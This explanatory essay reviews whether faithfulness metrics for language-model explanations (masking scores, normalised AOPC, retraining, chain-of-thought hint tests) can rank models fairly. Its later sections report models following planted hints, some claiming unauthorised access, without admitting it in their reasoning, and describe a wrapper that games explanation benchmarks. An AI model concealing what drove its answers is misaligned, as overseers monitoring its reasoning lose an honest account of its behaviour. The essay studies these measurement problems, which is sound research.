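The Wikipedia gap comes mainly from the penalty for never flipping. Masking removed an average of 88.2% of the words per comment for RoBERTa, but 86 of those percentage points come from comments where its prediction never changed. For the rest, the average is (0.882 − 0.86) / 0.14, or about 16%. The same calculation gives 67% for BERT. RoBERTa's predictions therefore flipped after far fewer words were masked, when they flipped at all, and a fidelity score that counted only flips would put it well ahead. That comparison would also be unfair, because the two models flipped on different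 comments. But the ranking depends heavily on an arbitrary decision about how to score comments where the prediction never flips.

Whether a prediction flips depends partly on how the classifier labels nearly empty text. The film-review classifier predicts a positive review with 94.8% confidence when "words" is the only word left. A classifier that labeled such text negative would flip at some point and get a better score, even if it processed the full sentence in the same way.

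AOPC has no flip penalty, but the same leaning affects it. In the film review, the model's confidence recovers as "The" and "and" are masked. If it had stayed at 71.7% for those last two steps, the average drop would have been 17.3 points instead of 9.8.

### Text unlike anything in training

Classifiers are not normally trained on sentences made mostly of placeholders. *A Benchmark for Interpretability Methods in Deep Neural Networks* (2018) points out that when performance falls on such inputs, we can't tell whether the cause is the missing information or the unfamiliar input. It proposes ROAR, which also removes the top-ranked features from the training data and trains a new model on what is left. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026) calls this one of the more defensible tests, but notes that it takes a lot of computation because every point on the curve needs a full retraining.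 ROAR also doesn't help much with ranking two existing models, because it tests retrained networks instead of the originals.

Hase, Xie and Bansal (2021), in *The Out-of-Distribution Problem in Explainability and Search Methods for Feature Importance Explanations*, think the objection needs a better argument. For a given trained model, they say, replacing the words clearly caused the change in the prediction. But they object that the size of the change depends on things people don't expect an explanation to reflect, such as the random seed. Suppose someone trains BERT to judge the sentiment of single words, then tests explanations by swapping the word for a placeholder. Every score depends on the model's output for the placeholder. The model never saw a placeholder while learning the task, so the task's training data didn't determine that output.

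Hase and colleagues then trained BERT models on an extra copy of each text with most of the words hidden. This lowered accuracy by an average of 0.7 points over six datasets, but comprehensiveness fell much more. On BoolQ, a set of yes-or-no questions about Wikipedia passages, their best search method found explanations that scored 72.78 on ordinary models and 47.80 on the specially trained ones. Hase and colleagues warn against preferring the ordinary models as "more easily explained" when the difference comes from how they happen to behave on unfamiliar inputs. The extra training may also have changed which words the models rely on, so part of the fall could be a real difference between the two kinds of model. The scores cannot separate such a difference from the effect of unfamiliar inputs.

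Crothers and colleagues compared the vectors in each network's second-last layer before and after masking, and found that the average vector moved on every dataset. On SST-2, where texts average about twelve tokens, masking two words was enough to push the vectors well outside their usual range. On Wikipedia comments, RoBERTa's vectors moved less than BERT's, which may be why RoBERTa's predictions so rarely flipped. This evidence is suggestive, but it is a correlation in a handful of models, and the choice of placeholder could matter. Crothers and colleagues used the one that stands for unknown words. Hase and colleagues did not test that placeholder, but they found large differences among the alternatives. On SST-2, replacing words with zeros lowered BERT's accuracy by up to 10.45 points more than using the placeholder from its original training.

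### Robust models with low scores

Nearly 91% of the Wikipedia comments that Crothers and colleagues drew on are non-toxic. Deleting words from a non-toxic comment rarely makes it toxic, so a good classifier should keep its prediction, and RoBERTa mostly did. BERT changed its prediction on 91% of the comments in its sample. If that sample had roughly the same mix as the dataset, most of those changes were from non-toxic to toxic, and much of BERT's higher fidelity score came from labeling non-toxic comments as toxic once words were blanked out.

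Crothers and colleagues argue that masking can amount to an adversarial attack, a small change to the input that makes the model wrong without changing the right answer. In their example, a BERT classifier correctly labels a news item about a recall vote in Venezuela as world news, but switches to business news when "vote" is either replaced with "election" or hidden. An explanation that ranks "vote" first is faithful and deserves a high score. A classifier that kept the correct label after the synonym swap might well get a lower score, but that wouldn't make it harder to understand.

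Robustness does not always lower the score. Yoo and Qi found that adversarial training raised BERT's AOPC on IMDB from 7.78 to 10.74. Crothers and colleagues trained 32 classifiers on various attacks and found no consistent pattern. On unaltered Civil Comments, RoBERTa's fidelity rose from 5.0 to between 60.3 and 86.9, depending on the attack. On SST-2, it started at 45.5 and ended between 42.0 and 49.2. The same treatment is unlikely to have made the Civil Comments classifier vastly more transparent while leaving the SST-2 classifier about as transparent as before.

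### Are comparisons within one model safe?

Crothers and colleagues conclude that masking scores are meaningful for judging explanations of one model, but not for comparing the interpretability of different models. They propose calling what the scores measure "sensitivity to iterative masking". *Faithful to Whom?* (2023), the first version of their paper, called this kind of comparison "not principled in its current form", and the later version warns of "significant risks".

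The warning about comparing different models is justified for raw scores. The experiments show that gaps as large as the one Yoo and Qi interpreted can arise for reasons other than transparency. They do not show that BERT and RoBERTa are equally transparent, because nobody measured their transparency in another way. Scores might still be comparable between models that have learned to handle hidden words, as Hase and colleagues' models did. The definition of faithfulness in *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* (2026) requires that an attribution predict the effects of changing the input and that the model have trained on inputs changed in that way. Edin and colleagues instead rescale each score by the limits for that model and input.

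Masking scores can mislead even when they compare explanations of a single model, because the model's odd responses to masked text can favour one explanation over another. *Faithfulness Evaluation for Decoder-only LLM Attributions with Controlled Retained Information* (2026) argues that masking metrics may penalise some attribution methods unfairly because the amount of information removed differs between methods, and proposes a correction.

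The classifiers in these experiments are also small and old. The English BERT and RoBERTa have a little over 100 million parameters each, and Crothers and colleagues used one attribution method and one trained copy of each model per dataset. Their results are therefore weak evidence of how far masking scores would mislead for a current large language model. *From Plausible to Actionable* (2026) gives reasons to expect the scores to mislead more for large models. A large model may ignore the text and answer from what it learned in training, in which case hiding words changes nothing. It may also refuse to answer once the text looks unnatural, and a masking test would then record a large effect for whichever hidden word triggered the refusal.

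## Can a faithfulness score be put on one scale for all models?

Edin and colleagues start their case for rescaling with two linear models. Each has four inputs that can be 0 or 1:

model 1 = 0.2x₁ + 0.3x₂ + 0.1x₃ + 0.4x₄
model 2 = 0.0x₁ + 0.1x₂ + 0.7x₃ + 0.2x₄

Both models output 1 when all four inputs are 1. In a linear model, each input contributes exactly its weight, so the weights are a perfect attribution. If perfect attributions always got the same AOPC score, the two models would tie.

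Two further models combine their inputs with logic:

OR model = 0.7(x₁ or x₂) + 0.3(x₃ or x₄)
AND model = 0.7(x₁ and x₂) + 0.3(x₃ and x₄)

Either input is enough to produce the OR model's full output, so hiding x₁ alone changes nothing, whereas in the AND model it lowers the output by the full 0.7. The table below shows the drop in output after each input is hidden, in the orders that give the highest and lowest average drop. For the linear models, these orders are most important first and least important first, as ranked by the perfect attribution.

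| Model and order | 1 hidden | 2 hidden | 3 hidden | 4 hidden | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model 1, highest | 0.4 | 0.7 | 0.9 | 1.0 | 0.75 |
| Model 1, lowest | 0.1 | 0.3 | 0.6 | 1.0 | 0.50 |
| Model 2, highest | 0.7 | 0.9 | 1.0 | 1.0 | 0.90 |
| Model 2, lowest | 0.0 | 0.1 | 0.3 | 1.0 | 0.35 |
| OR model, highest | 0.0 | 0.7 | 0.7 | 1.0 | 0.60 |
| OR model, lowest | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.3 | 1.0 | 0.325 |
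| AND model, highest | 0.7 | 1.0 | 1.0 | 1.0 | 0.925 |
| AND model, lowest | 0.3 | 0.3 | 1.0 | 1.0 | 0.65 |

The perfect attribution scores 0.75 on comprehensiveness for model 1 and 0.90 for model 2. On sufficiency, where lower is better, it scores 0.50 for model 1 and 0.35 for model 2. Model 2 has better scores on both metrics only because it relies on fewer inputs. The gap is larger between the logical models, where even the worst possible order for the AND model has a comprehensiveness of 0.65, higher than the 0.60 of the best possible order for the OR model.

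### Rescaling by the best and worst orders

Edin and colleagues propose to measure where a score falls between the limits for that model and that input:

normalised AOPC = (score − lower limit) / (upper limit − lower limit)

The perfect attributions for models 1 and 2 now both get 1 on comprehensiveness and 0 on sufficiency. These scores use the formula in the paper's algorithm. The paper's printed equation subtracts the upper limit in the numerator instead of the lower one, which would lower every score by 1 without changing the rankings. The paper's reported scores lie between 0 and 1, so they match the algorithm.

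The difficulty is finding the limits. An exhaustive search tries every order in which one could hide the words, and N words have N! orders. For longer texts, Edin and colleagues use beam search, which they adapt from Zhou and Shah's *The Solvability of Interpretability Evaluation Metrics* (2022). It builds up the order one word at a time. At each step it extends every partial order it has kept by every remaining word, and then keeps only the B best results. One search looks for the highest score and another for the lowest. The number of times the model has to run grows roughly like this:

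| Words in the text | Plain AOPC | Beam search, B = 5 | Exhaustive search |
|---|---|---|---|
| 12 | 12 | 720 | 479,001,600 |
| 100 | 100 | 50,000 | about 10¹⁵⁸ |

Storing outputs reduces the computation an exhaustive search needs, since twelve words allow only 4,096 different masked texts, but that number doubles with each extra word. Beam search took about a minute per hundred-word text for BERT on one A100 GPU, and about ten minutes for texts of 512 tokens. It can miss the best order but can't produce a score beyond the true limit, so any error makes the range too narrow. Edin and colleagues choose the beam size, B, by doubling it until the limits stop changing. A B of five was enough on four of their five datasets, and on short reviews it gave nearly the same rankings as the exhaustive search. On AG-News, a collection of news articles, they needed a B of 1,000. They speculate that some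 articles contain groups of words that matter only when hidden together, which a search with a small B would miss.

Rescaling each text separately also has a drawback, because it can magnify small differences. If the best and worst orders for a text score 0.31 and 0.29, a difference of 0.01 covers half the normalised scale, yet that text counts as much in the average as one where the order matters a great deal.

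### How far the rankings moved

The experiments used twelve public classifiers built on BERT, RoBERTa, GPT-2 and DistilBERT, a smaller version of BERT. Each was trained on one of five datasets: Yelp reviews, IMDB film reviews, SST-2, AG-News, and SNLI, which asks how one sentence relates to another. On Yelp reviews of up to twelve words, the upper limit averaged about 0.3 for the RoBERTa model trained on IMDB and about 0.8 for the BERT model trained on Yelp. A raw score of 0.25 would be close to the best possible for the first model and poor for the second.

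The scores on those short reviews for DecompX, an attribution method that uses every layer of the network, show how much this can matter:

| Model | Raw comprehensiveness | Normalised, exhaustive search |
|---|---|---|
| BERT trained on Yelp | 0.61 | 0.69 |
| BERT trained on IMDB | 0.51 | 0.84 |
| RoBERTa trained on IMDB | 0.23 | 0.61 |

The two BERTs swap places, and RoBERTa goes from far behind the Yelp model to slightly behind it.

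For longer texts, Edin and colleagues compared the raw and normalised rankings using Kendall's correlation, which is the share of pairs that the two rankings put in the same order minus the share they put in opposite orders. A value of 1 means normalising did not change the ranking.

| Dataset | Comprehensiveness, models | Comprehensiveness, methods | Sufficiency, models | Sufficiency, methods |
|---|---|---|---|---|
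| Yelp | 0.87 | 0.97 | 0.47 | 0.97 |
| SST-2 | 0.89 | 0.90 | 0.43 | 0.92 |
| IMDB | 0.93 | 0.99 | 0.72 | 0.97 |
| SNLI | 0.71 | 0.81 | 1.00 | 0.86 |
| AG-News | 0.25 | 0.90 | 0.67 | 0.83 |

Rankings of models mostly changed more than rankings of attribution methods, as one would expect if the limits are a property of the model. Sufficiency on SNLI is an exception and comprehensiveness on SST-2 is nearly a tie, although Edin and colleagues call the pattern consistent across all datasets. On the three review datasets, the comprehensiveness rankings of models changed fairly little. The largest change, on AG-News, is based on only three models, so swapping two adjacent models is enough to lower the correlation from 1 to 0.33.

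These results call into question the eleven earlier studies that compared raw AOPC across models, though Edin and colleagues did not rerun any of them. Chen and Ji's finding that BERT-VMASK scores higher than ordinary BERT may or may not hold after normalisation, because even models this similar may have different limits. Edin and colleagues think that even two copies of one architecture that differ only in their random seed need normalising. Their twelve models include no such pair, so they have not tested this directly, but the toy models make it plausible, since models 1 and 2 differ only in their weights.

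Researchers have continued to compare raw scores. In *Don't Go Breaking My LLM*, which shares two authors with the normalisation paper, Tropeano, Maistro and colleagues (2026) removed up to 16 attention layers from five language models with 4 to 8 billion parameters. They measured unnormalised comprehensiveness and sufficiency with LIME and SHAP, and concluded that removing layers often makes explanations less faithful even when accuracy holds up. A fall in the raw score could also mean that the lowest and highest scores possible for the model had changed. Normalising the scores would have taken a lot of computation. Edin and colleagues say that the computation needed for beam search rises in proportion to model size, which implies about an hour for a hundred-token text on a model with 7 billion parameters. Tropeano and colleagues would have had to run 136,000 searches to cover 200 texts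 from each of eight datasets on 17 versions of each of the five models.

### What does a normalised gap mean?

Some gaps between models remain after normalisation. On the longer Yelp reviews, DecompX had a raw comprehensiveness of 0.63 for the BERT trained on film reviews and 0.29 for the RoBERTa trained on the same reviews. The normalised scores were 0.75 and 0.44, so the gap shrank only from 0.34 to 0.31. It was about as large on film reviews, at 0.71 against 0.43, and every other attribution method also did worse on RoBERTa.

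Most attribution methods make simplifying assumptions, for instance that each word contributes independently. Edin and colleagues suspect that this RoBERTa violates these assumptions more than BERT does, and they say that checking this would require studying the models' internal mechanisms.

If they are right, the gap reflects how existing attribution methods perform on these two models. Normalisation guarantees that RoBERTa has an equally good explanation, because the upper limit is itself the score of an explanation, namely the order of words that the search found. Zhou and Shah suggest that if a high score on comprehensiveness, sufficiency or a similar metric makes an explanation good, we could search for the explanation with the highest score. On SST-2 sentences, their search gave a RoBERTa classifier explanations with a comprehensiveness of 0.740, compared with 0.682 for LIME, 0.612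 for SHAP and 0.218 for random rankings. They worried that such explanations would exploit quirks of the metric or the model, but found no strong evidence of this, and the explanations also did well in tests where the right answer was known. *For Those Who Believe in Faithfulness* (2026) takes the same approach to images.

If an exhaustive search for the most comprehensive order replaced DecompX, every model would score 1 and the ranking would disappear. A normalised score therefore always depends on the method as well as the model, and the gap between BERT and RoBERTa could close if someone invents a method that suits RoBERTa.

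Eight methods all did worse on RoBERTa than on BERT, so anyone who must explain one of these two classifiers with current methods seems to have a reason to prefer BERT. This is a narrower claim than saying BERT is more transparent, because it concerns only how well current methods order words by importance. Even a perfect order leaves out most of what there is to know about a model. If model 1 had weights of 0.02, 0.03, 0.01 and 0.94, its inputs would keep the same order of importance and the perfect attribution would still score 1, although the model would depend almost entirely on one input.

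Normalisation can even hide a difference in transparency. Model 2 ignores x₁ and relies mostly on x₃, so it is a little easier to follow by hand than model 1, which makes it slightly more simulatable in Lipton's sense. The raw scores happen to reflect this difference, but normalisation removes it. Edin and colleagues recommend measuring it separately, using the entropy of the attributions, which is higher when the inputs share influence more evenly. The entropy is 1.85 bits for model 1 and 1.16 bits for model 2, out of a maximum of 2.

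The size of a normalised gap is also hard to interpret, because fixing both ends of a scale does not fix the middle. Take an attribution that ranks the four inputs at random and so tells a reader nothing. Averaged over all 24 orders, its comprehensiveness comes out as follows:

| Model | Random, raw | Random, normalised |
|---|---|---|
| Model 1 | 0.625 | 0.50 |
| Model 2 | 0.625 | 0.50 |
| OR model | 0.417 | 0.33 |
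| AND model | 0.833 | 0.67 |

Even after normalisation, a random ranking, which is useless as an explanation, scores twice as high on the AND model as on the OR model. Setting random rankings to 0 and the best order to 1 would fix this, but the worst order would then score −0.5 on the OR model and −2 on the AND model. Shifting and stretching each model's scale can make two points match, but the others may still differ. The scores of 0.75 and 0.44 are therefore hard to compare without knowing what random rankings score on each of the two classifiers.

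### Why no attribution method suits every model

The suspicion of a mismatch has some theory behind it. Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues (2022), in *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution*, study attribution methods with two properties:

- *Completeness*: the attributions add up to the model's output for this input minus its average output over a set of baseline inputs.
- *Linearity*: if the model is a sum of separate functions, one for each feature, then each feature gets the attribution it would get if its own function were the whole model.

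SHAP and integrated gradients both satisfy completeness, which means that the attributions add up to the difference between the model's score for an input and its score for a baseline. This reveals little about what happens if a feature changes slightly. Imagine two lending models whose only input is income. Both give a score of 0.2 to a baseline applicant with no income and 0.7 to an applicant who earns $50,000, so income gets an attribution of 0.5 in both. But the first model's score may still be rising at $50,000, while the second's may have peaked at $40,000 and be falling. A slightly higher income would then raise the applicant's score in the first model and lower it in the second, even though the attributions are identical.

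Bilodeau and colleagues prove that this is always possible for a flexible enough class of models, which includes neural networks of moderate size. Choose any behaviour near the input and any attribution for the feature, and some model in the class has both. Now suppose a person uses the attribution to decide between two hypotheses about the model's local behaviour. Let specificity be the chance of correctly keeping the first hypothesis, and sensitivity the chance of correctly rejecting it, each taken for the least favourable model. Then

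specificity ≤ 1 − sensitivity,

which is no better than a coin flip.

This is a worst case, and the methods might work better on trained networks. To check, Bilodeau and colleagues trained ten networks on each of five tabular and three image datasets. They tested whether each method could tell if raising a feature would raise the output, and if the output was sensitive to the feature at all. SHAP and integrated gradients were close to random guessing in almost every experiment. LIME and plain gradients sometimes did much better on the tabular data, but no method did well on the images.

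The theorems do not apply to linear models, which these methods explain correctly. The theorems cover continuous inputs, and discrete inputs with more than a few values. A word that is either hidden or visible has only two values, so the theorems don't show how well SHAP predicts the effect of hiding words. *Sum-of-Parts* (2023) has a related result for much simpler functions, with a single group of correlated features, and proposes scoring groups of features instead of individual features.

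The main lesson for ranking models is that a method can succeed on one model and fail on another that behaves identically near the input, because the two behave differently far from it. Bilodeau and colleagues show that running the model many times can answer the same questions even when the method fails. In one example with ten features, about 20,000 runs can detect over 90% of the cases where small changes affect the output, with no false alarms, provided the output cannot change too steeply. A model on which SHAP fails may therefore still be transparent to someone who asks a precise question and queries it directly.

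### Retraining and training with gaps

Normalisation does not solve the other problem with masking, because its upper and lower limits also come from the model's responses to unfamiliar, masked text. Two methods address this by changing the models' training data.

ROAR trains new models on data with the top-ranked features removed. *A Benchmark for Interpretability Methods in Deep Neural Networks* shows how much a model's unfamiliarity with damaged inputs can affect its accuracy. An image classifier was right on 76.68% of ordinary ImageNet photographs, but its accuracy fell to 0.5% when a random 90% of the pixels were replaced by a constant. New networks trained on photographs damaged in the same way reached 63.53%, so most of the useful information was still there. Under ROAR, several popular attribution methods were no better than random rankings at finding the important pixels.

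If accuracy falls after retraining, the removed pixels were probably informative. If it does not fall, they may have been useless, or other pixels may carry the same information. The test is also flawed because retraining leaks the correct label, as Madsen, Reddy and Chandar point out in *Faithfulness Measurable Masked Language Models* (2023). *Geometric Remove-and-Retrain (GOAR)* (2024) describes several later variants, including EVAL-X, which trains a single substitute model on inputs with random gaps. Like ROAR, these variants can help compare attribution methods, but they test substitutes instead of the models to be ranked.

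Madsen and colleagues avoid substitutes by training the model to handle missing words. While fine-tuning RoBERTa for a task, they leave half of each batch of texts intact and hide a random share of the words, from none to all, in each text of the other half. Across 16 datasets with five random seeds each, this did not lower accuracy on ordinary text, although training took about twice as many passes through the data. When every word was hidden, ordinary RoBERTa did worse than always guessing the most common answer, while the specially trained version did about as well as that guess. They also compared the network's internal activations on masked text with those on validation data. Only the specially trained models consistently passed, though passing means only that the test found no sign of unfamiliar input.

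If two developers both trained their models this way, that would remove one problem in comparing their masking scores, but the limits would still differ. Madsen and colleagues' own scale illustrates this. They measure how much faster performance falls when words are hidden in an explanation's order than in a random one, as a percentage of what they take to be the best possible result. On SST-2, plain gradients scored 40.4% and explanations from beam search 187.3%. On bAbI-2, an artificial question-answering task, the figures were 96.3% and 139.2%. Scores can pass 100% because some explanations distinguish words that support the prediction from words that oppose it. Hiding only the supporting words can push the model to the opposite answer, which is worse than guessing. Which RoBERTa scores higher also depends on the explanation method, with the one trained on bAbI-2 ahead under gradients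 and the one trained on SST-2 ahead under beam search.

The natural next step would be to combine this training with normalisation and a random baseline, which neither study does. The training would also need to work for models that generate text. Madsen and colleagues used a model whose original training already included some masked words, and they expect the training to be harder to apply to text generators.

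### Raising the score without changing the explanations

The differences between models discussed so far were accidental, but a developer can deliberately raise a model's score much further. In *Goodhart's Law Applies to NLP's Explanation Benchmarks*, Hsia, Pruthi and colleagues (2023) wrap a classifier in a second program that predicts whether a text is an ordinary one, only the words highlighted by an explanation, or a text with those words removed. Ordinary texts go to the original classifier, so their predictions and explanations stay essentially the same. If the highlighted words are missing, the wrapper reports zero confidence in the original prediction. If only the highlighted words are present, it reports complete confidence.

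Their results on film reviews, where the classifier's F1 score stayed at 92.4 throughout, were:

| Explanation method | Comprehensiveness, original | Comprehensiveness, wrapped |
|---|---|---|
| Attention weights | 0.18 | 0.89 |
| Integrated gradients | 0.26 | 0.83 |
| LIME | 0.38 | 0.82 |
| Random words | 0.01 | 0.65 |

Randomly chosen words score higher on the wrapped classifier than any real method does on the original one. Wrapping therefore raises the score a lot without making the classifier more transparent. If anything, the extra network makes it harder to understand.

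Normalising would probably not expose the trick, because the wrapped model's explanations already score close to the highest value that any ordering of the words could reach, so they would stay near the top of the rescaled range. EVAL-X, which uses an independent model for scoring, can also be gamed. Hsia and colleagues got optimal scores on it with explanations that merely encode the answer. An explanation could do this by highlighting a full stop in every positive review and a comma in every negative one.

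Researchers who train both models themselves have little reason to worry about a deliberate wrapper, but a regulator or customer comparing models from two companies has more reason to, especially if the companies know which metric will decide the ranking. Training a model to do well on the metric could also unintentionally produce a milder version of the same behaviour, because it would reward any change in how the model treats masked text that raises its score, whether or not the change makes the model easier to understand.

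## Do scores for chain-of-thought faithfulness rank models consistently?

Word-masking tests depend on an attribution method, which may suit one model better than another. Chains of thought don't need one, because each model writes its own explanation in ordinary language. They still need a test of faithfulness, because a model can write a convincing chain of thought that leaves out whatever determined its answer. *CoT Is Not Explainability* (2025) estimates that 244 of 1,000 recent papers using chains of thought also present them as a way to make a model interpretable.

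### Planting a hint

The best-known test works like this:

1. Ask the model a multiple-choice question and record its answer.
2. Ask the question again with a hint that points to a different answer, such as a remark that a Stanford professor favours B.
3. Keep only the cases where the answer changes to the hinted one.
4. Check whether the chain of thought acknowledges the hint.

The score is the share of the kept cases in which the model's reasoning acknowledges the hint. In these cases the model changed its answer, which is good evidence that the hint mattered, so a faithful account should mention the hint. Calculating the score doesn't require examining the model's internals.

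The idea goes back to *Language Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (Turpin and colleagues, 2023), which put biasing features into the prompt, for instance in the worked examples before a question. According to *Measuring Faithfulness in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (Lanham, Chen and colleagues, 2023), the answers followed the bias while the reasoning gave some other explanation. A forum essay, *the case for CoT unfaithfulness is overstated*, explains that if a feature of the prompt changes the answer but never appears in the reasoning, the answer does not depend on the written reasoning alone. A handful of such cases is enough to prove that chains of thought are not always faithful. To rank models, the rate of such cases also has to mean the same thing for each model.

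Chen, Benton and colleagues (2025), in *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think*, used the test to compare models, planting six kinds of hint. According to *Reasoning for No Reason*, Claude 3.5 Sonnet judged whether the models' reasoning referred to the hints. The Decoder, a technology news site, reports the overall rates and the rates for problematic hints. TechSpot reports the rates for a hint that begins by telling the model it has gained unauthorised access to a system.

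| Hints | Claude 3.7 Sonnet | DeepSeek-R1 |
|---|---|---|
| All six kinds | 25% | 39% |
| Problematic hints | 20% | 29% |
| Unauthorised access only | 41% | 19% |

The often-quoted 39% for DeepSeek-R1 is its faithfulness rate across all six kinds of hint, although Young (2026) introduces it in *Measuring Faithfulness Depends on How You Measure* as the rate for sycophantic hints, which appeal to someone's opinion. DeepSeek-R1 scores higher than the other model overall but much lower on unauthorised-access hints, so anyone using these scores to choose between the two would first have to decide which hints matter.

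### Three graders, one set of answers

Young tested how much the result depends on the grader. The data come from a companion study, *Lie to Me* (2026), in which Young put 498 questions from two benchmarks, MMLU and GPQA Diamond, to 12 open-weight models, whose weights anyone can download. In 10,276 cases, a model changed its answer to match a hint. Young then graded the reasoning in all of these cases in three ways:

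- *Pattern matching*: a program looks for 38 patterns of words, such as a reference to what the professor suggested.
- *Pipeline*: the same program runs first, and three language models vote on any text that it does not match.
- *Sonnet*: Claude Sonnet 4 judges whether the hint served as a reason for the answer.

The overall rates were 74.4%, 82.6% and 69.7%. The ranking of the models also changed with the grader:

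| Model | Cases | Pattern matching | Pipeline | Sonnet | Rank, pipeline | Rank, Sonnet |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale | 899 | 94.4% | 97.6% | 89.9% | 2 | 1 |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 769 | 78.4% | 94.7% | 84.9% | 5 | 2 |
| OLMo-3.1-32B | 997 | 66.5% | 71.9% | 81.0% | 9 | 3 |
| Step-3.5-Flash | 750 | 93.2% | 96.0% | 75.3% | 3 | 4 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 1,193 | 91.6% | 94.8% | 74.8% | 4 | 5 |
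| MiniMax-M2.5 | 554 | 85.5% | 91.2% | 73.1% | 6 | 6 |
| Qwen3.5-27B | 1,308 | 97.5% | 98.9% | 68.3% | 1 | 7 |
| ERNIE-4.5-21B | 900 | 67.6% | 75.1% | 62.8% | 8 | 8 |
| Nemotron-Nano-9B | 732 | 37.5% | 67.4% | 60.9% | 10 | 9 |
| OLMo-3-7B | 580 | 70.9% | 80.2% | 56.9% | 7 | 10 |
| QwQ-32B | 982 | 55.1% | 66.5% | 56.3% | 11 | 11 |
| Seed-1.6-Flash | 612 | 26.5% | 37.1% | 39.7% | 12 | 12 |

When Sonnet replaces the pipeline, Qwen3.5-27B falls from first place to seventh and OLMo-3.1-32B rises from ninth to third. The rank correlation between the two orderings is 0.67. With only 12 models, its 95% confidence interval runs from 0.16 to 0.90, so the true agreement could be anywhere from slight to very good.

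Of the 66 possible pairs of models, 15 change order, and 11 of those involve Qwen3.5-27B or OLMo-3.1-32B. The ends of the ranking are steadier, with DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale first or second under all three graders and Seed-1.6-Flash always last. The data therefore support the conclusion that DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale acknowledged these hints more often than Seed-1.6-Flash, but not an order for the middle of the table, where the differences between several models could also be due to chance. In *Lie to Me*, Young writes that the relative rankings remain stable under the pipeline and Sonnet, which seems too strong a claim for the same data.

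Young had no human labels for these cases, so the study does not show which grader is most accurate. Human labels would help only if the labelers agreed on what counts as acknowledging a hint.

### Mentioning a hint and depending on it

Suppose a model changes its answer to B after a hint that a professor suggested B. Its reasoning mentions the professor's suggestion but adds that a careful analysis of the chemistry also leads to B. Pattern matching detects the mention and classifies the reasoning as faithful. Sonnet classifies it as unfaithful because the text presents the analysis, not the professor's suggestion, as the reason for the answer. Young calls these two standards mention and dependence, and considers both defensible.

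The model gave a different answer without the hint, so its claim to have reached B independently is probably false. Sonnet's verdict is reasonable if the score should measure how accurately the text describes the cause of the answer. But readers can still learn from the text that a professor's opinion was involved, which may be enough for someone deciding whether to double-check the answer.

The choice matters much more for some hints than for others:

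| Hint | Cases | Pipeline | Sonnet |
|---|---|---|---|
| A professor favours this answer | 2,034 | 97.3% | 53.9% |
| The model gave this answer before | 650 | 68.6% | 35.5% |
| Data attached to the question include this answer | 1,531 | 60.4% | 69.9% |
| The automatic grader expects this answer | 2,829 | 80.6% | 77.7% |
| Someone obtained this answer without authorisation | 3,232 | 88.4% | 79.4% |

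For the professor hints, there were 883 cases where the pipeline found an acknowledgement and Sonnet did not, and only 2 where the reverse happened. Random errors would be more evenly split. Qwen3.5-27B also lost its lead on these hints. Sonnet judged that it acknowledged 96.4% of the grader hints that changed its answer, but only 24.2% of the professor hints.

The difference between mention and dependence does not explain every disagreement. The three models in the pipeline had the same instructions as Sonnet, to judge whether the answer depended on the hint, but they saw only texts that the word patterns had missed. The pipeline therefore tests some texts for mention and the rest for dependence. The three models also read only the first 4,000 characters of each text. OLMo-3.1-32B typically wrote about 3,290 tokens of reasoning, which is several times as long, so they may have missed acknowledgements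 that came late. This might partly explain why OLMo does worse under the pipeline.

### Every model faces a different set of cases

Even with a perfect grader, the test would score models on different sets of cases, because its third step keeps only those where the hint swayed the model. Young scored MiniMax-M2.5 on 554 cases and Qwen3.5-27B on 1,308. Models also differ in which hints sway them, and this alone can produce different scores for two models that behave identically once swayed.

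For example, suppose two models each have 400 cases in which a hint changed their answer, and both acknowledge 53.9% of the professor hints and 79.4% of the unauthorised-answer hints. If 100 of the first model's cases come from professor hints and 300 from unauthorised answers, it scores 73.0%. If the second model has 300 and 100, it scores 60.3%. Comparing models separately on each kind of hint, or giving each kind a fixed weight, would correct for the different mix of hints, but the models would still be scored on different questions.

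It is also debatable whether the score should ignore how often hints work. Dhoot's *CoT monitoring still only breaks on simple tasks*, a write-up of a study of 11 models, separates a model's susceptibility to hints from how often it conceals their influence. These two factors can affect a model's rank in opposite ways. Seed-1.6-Flash comes last in Young's data, but by Sonnet's verdicts it followed a hint without acknowledging it on roughly 15% of all hinted questions. The figure for Qwen3.5-27B is about 17%, because hints changed its answers more than twice as often, so Seed-1.6-Flash ranks ahead of it on this measure. The rate over all hinted questions is more useful to someone worried about undisclosed influence, while Young's score is more useful for judging how far to trust an admission.

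Some newer models give the test fewer cases to score. Anthropic has reported that Claude Opus 4 used such clues much less often than earlier Claude models did, and in some settings hardly at all. Dhoot still found that models followed simple hints without admitting it at a rate well above the baseline. *CoTs remain monitorable when being unfaithful requires computation* (2026) covers harder hints that the model has to work out. It reports that no combination of model and kind of hint had a rate of unmentioned hint-following above 0.30.

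### Wording, and which text the grader reads

DeepSeek-R1 scored 39% in the study by Chen, Benton and colleagues and 74.8% in Young's *Lie to Me*, although both used a version of Claude Sonnet as the judge. Young suggests that the model may have changed between the studies, that the judges may have applied different criteria, and that the hints in *Lie to Me* were more explicit. Chen, Benton and colleagues conveyed the grader hint through Python code, while Young stated it in plain English. *Unspoken Hints* (2025) found that a hint's form had an even larger effect on mathematics problems. Models acknowledged a correct hint over 80% of the time when it was an equation, but often less than 10% of the time when it was just the answer.

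The effect of wording may also differ between models. Young cites a study by Cornish and Rogers in which DeepSeek-R1 acknowledged 94.6% of harmful hints and fewer than 2% of helpful ones. A model that acknowledged 50% of each would rank far below DeepSeek-R1 on harmful hints and far above it on helpful ones.

The ranking also depends on where the grader looks. Many reasoning models first write a long stretch of working, called thinking tokens, and then a shorter answer for the user. Young searched both for keywords, which is a cruder method than asking Sonnet:

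| Model | Hint appears in the thinking | Hint appears in the answer |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale | 97.8% | 5.3% |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 93.0% | 0.0% |
| Qwen3.5-27B | 99.3% | 79.9% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 95.5% | 72.5% |
| Seed-1.6-Flash | 59.5% | 29.8% |

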